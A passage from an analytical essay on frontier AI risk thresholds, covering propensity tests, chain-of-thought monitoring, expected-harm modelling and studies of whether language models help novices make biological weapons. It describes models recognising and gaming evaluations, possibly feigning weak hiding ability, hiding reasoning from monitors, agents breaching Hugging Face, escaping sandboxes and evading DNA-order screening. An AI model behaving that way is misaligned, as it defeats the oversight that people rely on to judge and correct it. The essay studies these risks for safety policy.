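The usual answer is that propensity gets harder to test as models improve. Gibbs quotes Christiano's warning that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested", and reports that Christiano thinks such systems already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. A model may therefore pass a propensity test because it recognised the test rather than because it is safe.

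Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test would catch 80% of such models if they didn't recognise it. Assume that safe models always pass. After a pass, the chance of a dangerous tendency falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

Now suppose dangerous models recognise the test three times out of four and behave well whenever they do. The test catches only 20% of them, and after a pass the chance is

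(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8%

The developer has run the same test and got the same result, but has learned almost nothing.

Perfectly disguised tests would not solve the whole problem either. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay by Joe Carlsmith, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to seize power, so they have to infer how it would behave from situations where much less is at stake. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

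Pachocki describes weaknesses in both main ways to train good behaviour. Rewarding it during training works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. Training on examples of well-behaved AI can shape a model more broadly, but heavy training on very difficult goals may then teach the model to bend its good principles to permit whatever achieves the goal.

These points make a strong case against relying on a clean result from a propensity test, but they don't establish that the model's propensity is bad. If the developer dismissed every good result as a possible trick, no evidence could reassure it, and an autonomy threshold would become a permanent ban. A more workable rule is to demand stronger evidence as the possible damage grows. A model that can disable the company's monitoring needs a much more convincing record than one that can delete a few files.

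### Limits based on monitoring

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI had already called for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September.

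Starting with monitoring partly avoids the dispute about propensity. A tester can instruct a model to hide a forbidden action and count how often the monitors notice. That measures an ability, so the tester needn't know whether the model would ever choose to hide anything. (A model could still pretend to be bad at hiding.)

OpenAI has relied mainly on reading models' chains of thought. It rewards the results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to conceal bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable. Agents now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Improvements in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, also let models do more without writing down any reasoning.

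To measure general progress, OpenAI proposes perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity is better.

O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens, and that it doesn't track autonomy or real-world risk well. Testers can partly fix the first problem by scoring models per byte of text. The second is more serious, because reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. Still, if better pretraining lets models do more without visible reasoning, falling perplexity may be an early sign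 that monitoring is about to get harder.

The decision also needn't rest on the score alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and that reviewers would still have to judge separately whether people can monitor the model well enough to continue.

This proposal would give autonomy more weight by letting a failure of oversight stop development before any weapons test had found a problem. It also doesn't assume misalignment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

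OpenAI hasn't proposed a level for the first limit, a body to check compliance, or a penalty for companies that ignore the rules. It argues that shared rules are needed because a company that slows down alone falls behind, and says its own September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The same pressure would give each company a reason to judge its own models monitorable, so an outside judge would need to do the check and have the power to say no.

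## The case for weighing both by expected harm

The main arguments for misuse thresholds and for autonomy thresholds don't settle which kind deserves more weight. On a third view, neither deserves priority in advance. A developer should estimate how much harm each danger would add, using the same units for both, and put its strictest safeguards where the estimate is highest. It should revise these priorities if the estimates change.

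Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose basing thresholds on expected harm. They distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. For example, US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight hours.

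A regulator can state risk thresholds for every danger in deaths or dollars, and so hold all dangers to the same level of risk. Capability thresholds have no shared unit, so a developer that sets one for autonomy and another for persuasion may accept far more risk from one capability than from the other without noticing.

### Attempts, success and harm

For each pathway to harm, the calculation is

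expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the difference it makes, summed over all the pathways:

added harm = sum of (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

The formula also works for accidents if an "attempt" means one run of an agent and a "success" means a run that goes disastrously wrong.

People attacked computer networks long before chatbots existed, so only the increase in expected harm from misuse counts against AI. Loss of control over an advanced AI system has no such baseline, because it was impossible before those systems existed, so all of its expected harm counts.

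Koessler and colleagues insist on measuring increases in absolute rather than relative terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. By this method, "significant" uplift would have to mean a large absolute increase.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two people a year try to release a pathogen, and each success would kill a million people. A chatbot's answers raise their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, which adds

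2 × (0.003 − 0.001) × 1,000,000 = 4,000 expected deaths a year

Meanwhile, companies start ten million agent runs a year. Each run has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing an accident that kills 4,000 people, which adds

10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 4,000 = 4,000 expected deaths a year

By this measure the two dangers deserve equal weight, even though the chatbot triples a terrorist's chances and almost every agent run is harmless.

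If one of the two attackers runs ten agents, each of which makes a separate attempt, there are eleven attempts a year instead of two. The table gives the expected deaths.

| Attempts per year | 0.1% chance of success | 0.3% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 11 | 11,000 | 33,000 |

Better answers alone add 4,000 deaths, and extra attempts alone add 9,000. Together they add 31,000, so 18,000 of those deaths come from the combination. A developer that estimated uplift and autonomy separately and added the results would miss more than half of the harm. It also couldn't assign those 18,000 deaths to one kind of threshold, since removing either the advice or the agents would prevent them.

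Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because ten copies of an agent may all make the same mistake. Laboratory work would also limit how many attempts a biological attacker could make.

The least certain input is probably the accident rate. At one in a million, agents add 40,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as the chatbot's answers, but at one in a hundred million they add only 400. The ranking therefore depends on a number that is very hard to measure in advance. After a million test runs without an accident, a developer could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about three in a million, which is thirty times the rate in the example. Lowering that limit to one in ten million would take about 30 million accident-free runs, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

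### Turning scenarios into estimates

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to replace invented numbers with reasoned ones. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider danger.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes, the steps of the attack, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI.
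4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how a model with a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that produces a range of outcomes.

The second step helps compare uplift with autonomy because it separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes. Good advice may lead more people to try, while agents let each person try more often.

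In the fifth step, an expert might assume that a certain coding task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, then estimate the chance that a criminal group with that model could write a particular piece of malware. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discuss and revise their answers. One scenario can take a month of part-time work.

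To check the third step, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved one reviewer in a field with plenty of data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine attack scenarios, with nine experts estimating the uplift.

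Murray and colleagues want the method to cover loss of control as well, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. They also acknowledge that their way of choosing scenarios favours attacks that have happened before and may leave out new ones, such as an AI agent acting as the attacker. They defend this for forecasts of the next twelve months, but it seriously biases comparisons of misuse with autonomy, because most past cases involve misuse.

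### What public access might cost

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used the formula to compare companies' cyber thresholds. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the world, and on global security spending. Reported losses are much smaller, with $16.6 billion reported to the FBI in 2024.

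Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, which makes $80 billion. They then assumed that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add a fifth more attempts, and that 12% of these would succeed:

16,000,000 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

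Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm would total $67.9 billion a year if the public could use the model freely. Nearly three quarters of this would come from common crimes that are cheap to commit, such as phishing and simple malware, rather than from the sophisticated intrusions that frontier thresholds usually describe.

This calculation includes only the extra attempts. If the original 80 million attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. But Anterola and colleagues also subtracted nothing for defenders' use of AI. They calculate that about $18 billion would remain even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from the cheap, common crimes.

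They then asked how far a developer would have to cut exposure, meaning the harm under restricted access as a share of the harm under public access. To stay under $1 billion a year, a figure they borrowed from SB 53, exposure would have to fall to

$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

The limit depends heavily on the baseline. It would be about 7% with $100 billion of existing cybercrime and about 0.7% with $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues estimated that limiting access to vetted customers would reduce the added harm to $0.32 billion, but they assumed rather than measured how well the vetting would work. Their firmest conclusion is that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, because even the lowest baseline gives $13.6 billion.

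For a model that only its developer can use, the estimate is less than $10 million. This includes misuse by employees and theft of the model, but not attacks that an agent carries out without being told to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. A risk model based on misuse by outsiders therefore assigns almost no harm to internal use, where people who worry about autonomy expect harm to start.

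### Where the common unit runs out

Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological weapons, with deaths in place of dollars, and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical estimate. Researchers can count cyberattacks and correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three terms of the formula are hypothetical, and expert guesses about them can't be compared with outcomes. No existing test combines coverage of the whole process, room for better models to score higher, and the trust of several independent groups.

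They instead specify a future threshold, which would apply when simulations based on expert estimates showed a large enough increase in the chance of success, such as a doubling. The increase would have to come from the hardest practical stages. Biological weapons therefore provide the strongest argument for misuse thresholds, but there is no usable estimate of their expected harm yet.

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues abandoned expected harm because they considered it infeasible to model how unprecedented research automation would lead to harm. They instead proposed a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. A developer would cross it if progress ran at five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

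They chose this level because it is roughly the least that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already accept. Anthropic's doubling, sustained for a year, produces twelve months of extra progress. Five times the usual speed produces the same amount in three months:

(2 − 1) × 12 = (5 − 1) × 3 = 12

To measure speed, they would use a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. As a trial, they used Anthropic's own version of the index to compare Claude Mythos Preview with a model Anthropic released 134 days earlier. The score rose from 145 to 161, a rate of about 44 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of about 16. Progress was 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

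Measuring speed has a practical advantage because outsiders can check a change in benchmark scores much more easily than a forecast of deaths. But it leaves the common scale incomplete, because developers have no exchange rate for judging whether a fivefold speedup is worse than $67.9 billion of cybercrime. They therefore can't use this method to decide how to divide testers or money between the two risks.

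The effects of faster research can be partly converted into expected harm. If faster research brings a dangerous capability six months before its safeguards are ready, the total includes six months of harm that the safeguards would have prevented. At the invented rate of 4,000 deaths a year, that is 2,000 deaths. This figure doesn't cover the chance that people lose control of the systems doing the research. Anterola and colleagues name that danger but don't estimate it, and leaving it out of an expected-harm total would in effect count it as zero.

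### How experts rank the dangers

Expert opinion is the obvious substitute where records are missing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The experts answered in three rounds and could read each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

Survey respondents estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause harm at different levels of severity over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions. The table gives average estimates for three of the risks. "Current practice" assumes no new measures against AI risks, and "practical measures" assumes cost-effective ones.

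| Risk | What the category covers | Catastrophe, current practice | Catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to cause mass harm | 21% | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Harm through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misalignment | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | About 17% | 9% |

The 17% follows from the eight-point fall that Saeri and colleagues report. The panel therefore ranked misuse only slightly above misalignment. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, includes 17%. The dangerous capabilities category doesn't help separate the two risks, since it covers both misuse and misalignment.

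The estimates also came from different groups of experts. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers, and specialists may worry most about their own subject. Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to pick their top three concerns from the whole list. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of experts picked. Misalignment was not among the top five.

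The wording may have favoured misuse, too. If an expert counted a year's cybercrime as one outcome, a 20% rise from $500 billion would add the $100 billion needed to qualify as "catastrophic". Misalignment has no comparable existing losses to add to. The probability of passing that minimum also doesn't measure expected harm, because a $100 billion loss and the death of most of humanity both count as "catastrophic".

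The absolute figures look high compared with those from forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The tournaments used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Saeri and colleagues still warn that subject experts may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters.

Averages also hide how much experts disagree about loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes an earlier finding that some experts consider it implausible within several years, while others consider it likely. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. Their last round took place months before the Hugging Face breach, so the panel's views may have changed.

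### Guessed inputs

The most obvious complaint is that expected-harm estimates are guesses multiplied together. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best risk-modeling methods, even though the EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to use them. Methods from nuclear power assume that engineers can list in advance how a reactor might fail, but general-purpose AI works in settings too varied for such a list.

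A company could also choose estimates that suit it. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to estimate low, and that the calculation can make those estimates look more rigorous than they are. One remedy they suggest is to have a different assessor estimate the risk at each stage of an attack, so that no one person can easily steer the total. Regulators could also check the estimates, though they would need considerable expertise.

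A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it wrote the level down, so refusing to estimate doesn't remove the guesswork. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from other dangerous industries, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A written estimate at least lets critics dispute a particular input. It can also be publicly shown to be wrong, for example if it forecasts a tenfold rise in cybercrime damage that doesn't happen.

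That kind of correction works much better for cybercrime than for pandemics or loss of control. Where the inputs are weak, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests a middle course that attaches numbers to otherwise qualitative ratings. For instance, a developer might place each danger in a band spanning a factor of ten. If misuse and autonomy fall in the same band, the developer shouldn't claim to know which is worse.

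Koessler and colleagues reach a similarly modest conclusion. They want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, and developers to base their decisions mainly on those thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test.

### Rare disasters

In the worked example, the two dangers have the same expected harm but would look very different. The agents have about a 63% chance of causing at least one accident in the first year, so people would probably learn about the problem quickly. The attackers have about a 0.6% chance of succeeding in any year, so a century would more likely than not pass without a successful attack, but a single one could kill a million people.

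Someone who cares especially about avoiding the largest disasters will therefore deny that the two deserve equal weight. Many regulators take a similar view and set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Extreme outcomes can also dominate the calculation. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people adds 8,000 expected deaths, twice as many as either danger in the example. A one-in-a-billion chance adds eight. No test can distinguish between those two probabilities, yet the choice between them could decide whether autonomy or misuse ranks as the greater danger.

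Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates risks in which a few enormous events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those separately. This would mean using expected harm for dangers like cybercrime and setting a separate limit on the chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The limit should apply to both engineered pandemics and loss of control, since either could be irreversible.

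### Defences and deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to concentrating on models, because they think harm depends more on defences and on how people deploy a model than on what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues, citing work by Kapoor and others, make the milder point that the risk also depends on how many malicious people there are, what resources they have, and how well society has prepared.

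This is a stronger objection to capability thresholds than to expected harm, because the formula can include defences and deployment. Better email filters lower the chance that phishing succeeds, and identity checks reduce the number of attackers who can use a model. In Anterola and colleagues' estimates, the same model adds $135.8 billion a year in expected harm if anyone can download it and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers can use it, a more than 400-fold difference. Under public access, switching to a noticeably weaker model lowers the total only from $67.9 billion to $55.9 billion. These figures illustrate the objection but don't prove it, because Anterola and colleagues chose the effects of deployment themselves.

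The same reasoning applies to autonomy. An agent that can only edit a draft document can do much less damage than an identical agent with a company's passwords and permission to spend money. A developer that took the objection seriously would set thresholds for combinations of ability and access. It might let a very capable agent work for a week in a sealed environment but require approval for every payment a weaker agent makes.

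A developer has to choose its safeguards before it knows every way a model will be used, and it controls deployment only while the model stays where the developer put it. A thief can remove the restrictions on a stolen model, and an agent that breaks out of its sandbox can act outside the limits the developer set. The more capable a model is at hacking and working autonomously, the less a developer can rely on deployment controls to keep the model safe.

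## Whether AI answers help people make biological or chemical weapons

A developer can't estimate the expected harm from misuse without knowing how much a model's advice raises an attacker's chance of success. Researchers have tried to measure this since early 2024, mostly for biology. They can't have people make real weapons, so they have used written plans, test questions and harmless laboratory work instead, and the results depend heavily on which they use. Models have raised novices' test scores a lot, but in the largest laboratory trial they made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work.

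### Written plans and test scores

RAND and OpenAI each published an early study in January 2024. RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and chatbots. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students written tasks about creating a biological threat. Those who could use GPT-4 did slightly better on average, but this difference wasn't significant either.

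The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, made the question more urgent. It has 279 practical questions about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack. The test also can't measure uplift, because nobody uses a model's help in it.

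In 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire a bioweapon, as part of its evaluations of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in these trials notable, but point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

Their own study had 57 participants, all with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems at a computer, either with the internet alone or with the internet and several models from the first half of 2025. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure compares odds:

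odds = p / (1 − p)

The accuracy itself was roughly 3.5 times as high, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, novices without them scored 5%, and experts using only the internet scored 22%. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts.

The models didn't help on a long virology design task, where the group without them scored 58% and the group with them scored 53%. Everyone received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part of the task, which was finding that paper. The evidence is weak, because some model refusals and a mistake in the instructions also affected the task. But it fits the idea that much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding the right information. A misuse threshold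 with a demanding counterfactual baseline would discount some of that value.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

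The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that would normally block dangerous exchanges. Participants received safety training but no instruction in technique, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

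The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people with models had completed the tasks, their group would have had the higher success rate.

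Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them.

In an analysis that they chose after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, their estimate was 1.32 times. Applied to the internet group's success rate, that gives

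6.6% × 1.32 ≈ 8.7%

This would be about one extra success for every fifty people who tried. Policies that refer to "meaningful" or "significant" uplift don't make clear whether that would count.

The table compares the main studies. All of the trials used people with internet access as the comparison group.

| Study | Who received help | What the researchers measured | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
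| RAND, 2024 | Small teams | Quality of written attack plans | Chatbots from 2023 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Written answers | GPT-4 | Small gain, not significant |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | Nobody | The model's own test score | Leading reasoning model of early 2025 | Better than 94% of experts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Very small groups of novices | Written plans for acquiring a weapon | Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 | Notable uplift |
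| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Answers to problems at a computer | Several from the first half of 2025 | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Hands-on laboratory work | Mid-2025, without classifiers | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |

### Why high scores didn't carry over

Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks and use the right technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photo of their work to a model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that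 models would have helped.

A reanalysis in November 2026 challenged many people's view that the trial proved laboratory skill was the obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio went through the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at one task that began with choosing which of the available materials to combine, a decision anyone could make at a computer.

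The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. But many had requested wrong ones too, and 27 of the 60 people who requested anything used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four others chose the wrong method. That left 29 whose plan could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part therefore changes from

12 / 56 ≈ 21%

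to

12 / 29 ≈ 41%

The 29 may have been more capable than the others to begin with, so we can't assume that 41% of everyone would have succeeded with better advice. Still, many people failed before their manual skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several consequential errors that 2026 models don't make, and that the older models were much worse at answering badly written questions. They think a new trial could find more uplift, which is plausible, but they tested the newer models' advice and not what novices would do with it.

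### What a null result on an older model can show

The laboratory trial was less sensitive than its designers had hoped. They had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the central tasks, but the actual rates were much lower. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Based on the trial, mid-2025 models probably made a novice at most 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, which is evidence against the most alarming claims about that generation of models. The trial also shows that a high virology score was a poor predictor of how much a model would help in the lab.

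The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. If it had found a large uplift, we could expect newer models without safeguards to help at least as much. The small uplift it found doesn't show that newer models would also help only a little, because better models may have removed whatever was holding novices back. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

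The trial also left out parts of a real attack, and these omissions bias the result in different directions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials or link the tasks into one continuous process, so a lone attacker would probably succeed less often than either group did. But a model might also help an attacker obtain materials and organise the work, which the trial didn't measure.

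### One answer, a long conversation or an agent

None of these trials isolated the effect of a single answer. In the laboratory trial, people who could use models sent about 23 prompts a day and attended an average of 37 sessions, or roughly 850 prompts each. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the scores of people with access to models improved over time on most problem sets, while the scores of people without access barely changed.

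If help builds up over a conversation, a developer can't measure uplift by grading individual answers. Testing only the developer's own model also gives an incomplete measure, because participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could take a question that one model refused or answered badly to another company's model.

In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Perhaps people who were struggling asked more questions, which would hide a benefit, or perhaps the models gave little useful help beyond basic instructions.

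AI agents may help people make weapons more than longer conversations would. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat novices who used the same kind of model. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. The novices evidently ignored or misapplied some of the models' good advice. An agent that does the computer work itself avoids that problem.

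*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on multi-step tasks that combine biology and software, and the leading agents match or exceed human experts. It also reports that a laboratory robot assembled DNA using instructions written by one of OpenAI's 2025 models. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments, automating laboratory work, and getting around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

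Misuse uplift is starting to include some autonomy. A novice who has an agent do the computer steps no longer needs to recognise a wrong answer at each one. Even a large, recent trial would not measure this change if its volunteers typed questions into a chatbot.

### The tacit-skill objection

Sceptics argue that a lack of information was never the main obstacle to biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* is a standard reference for the view that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and find difficult to write down. A chatbot can describe a technique but can't provide practical experience or a team that has solved the same problem before.

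In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply on behalf of SecureBio that the tacit knowledge argument lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to follow a complete procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the foundational skills. Those skills aren't rare, since US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

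The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Its designers expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without models managed it, which fits the reply. But about 19 out of 20 participants in each group failed to complete the central tasks, despite eight weeks of paid time in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. Some failed because of bad advice, which newer models may not give. I still expect a lack of tacit skill to stop many lone novices, but it seems unwise to rely on this when each new model may supply more of what they lack.

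It would stop fewer people who already have training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university-level biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues didn't find that prior experience changed the models' effect on cell culture, but this was a weak test because nearly all their participants had very little experience.

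Some evidence also comes from real use. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. Five cases are too few to show how often such use happens, and risky research isn't necessarily preparation for an attack. But these users were scientists, while most of the trials recruited novices.

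Obtaining materials is a separate obstacle, and probably a more important one for chemical weapons. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that a drug-discovery AI, run in reverse, could generate 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. To turn one into a weapon, someone would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned, and deliver it. According to the article, quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient. The laboratory trial can't show whether they are right, because it supplied the materials.

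### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic had to decide how to handle biological misuse before any of the large trials had reported. It concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't need ASL-3 protections, but it began preparing them because it thought upcoming models might, as it explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with those protections, though it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed, and that starting early let it refine the safeguards before it had to depend on them.

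Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He was concerned that a novice terrorist could make a far more destructive weapon with the model than without it. He said Opus 4 might be able to provide such help because "it’s close enough that we can’t rule it out".

OpenAI took a similar step that summer. In June it warned that its next models might help people with no scientific background make biological weapons, as Fortune (2025) reported. It then treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could operate a web browser and run code, as High in biology and chemistry, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

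Both companies had shifted the burden of proof, adding safeguards because tests no longer showed that their models were safe. This makes sense when a mistake could start a pandemic, and when a proper trial takes longer than the time between model releases. But such a rule applies more often when tests are weaker, so a developer may restrict useful work for years because of uncertainty alone.

In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that can serve both medicine and weapons. A week later, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the classifiers had been missing from contractors' chats for 11 months.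 Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so the risk was probably lower than the number of chats suggests, but the company had left a large gap in its main defence against this kind of misuse.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty getting around the safeguards, which is another reason for caution about them. But some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and the participants worked on test problems rather than real weapons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The bad advice in the laboratory trial did hold novices back, though nobody intended it to. A developer that misled users deliberately would also mislead any legitimate scientist it mistook for an attacker.

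### From known weapons to novel ones

Anthropic has since become firmer about known weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make such a weapon. The harder decision now concerns novel weapons, where the threshold is whether a model can stand in for rare experts.

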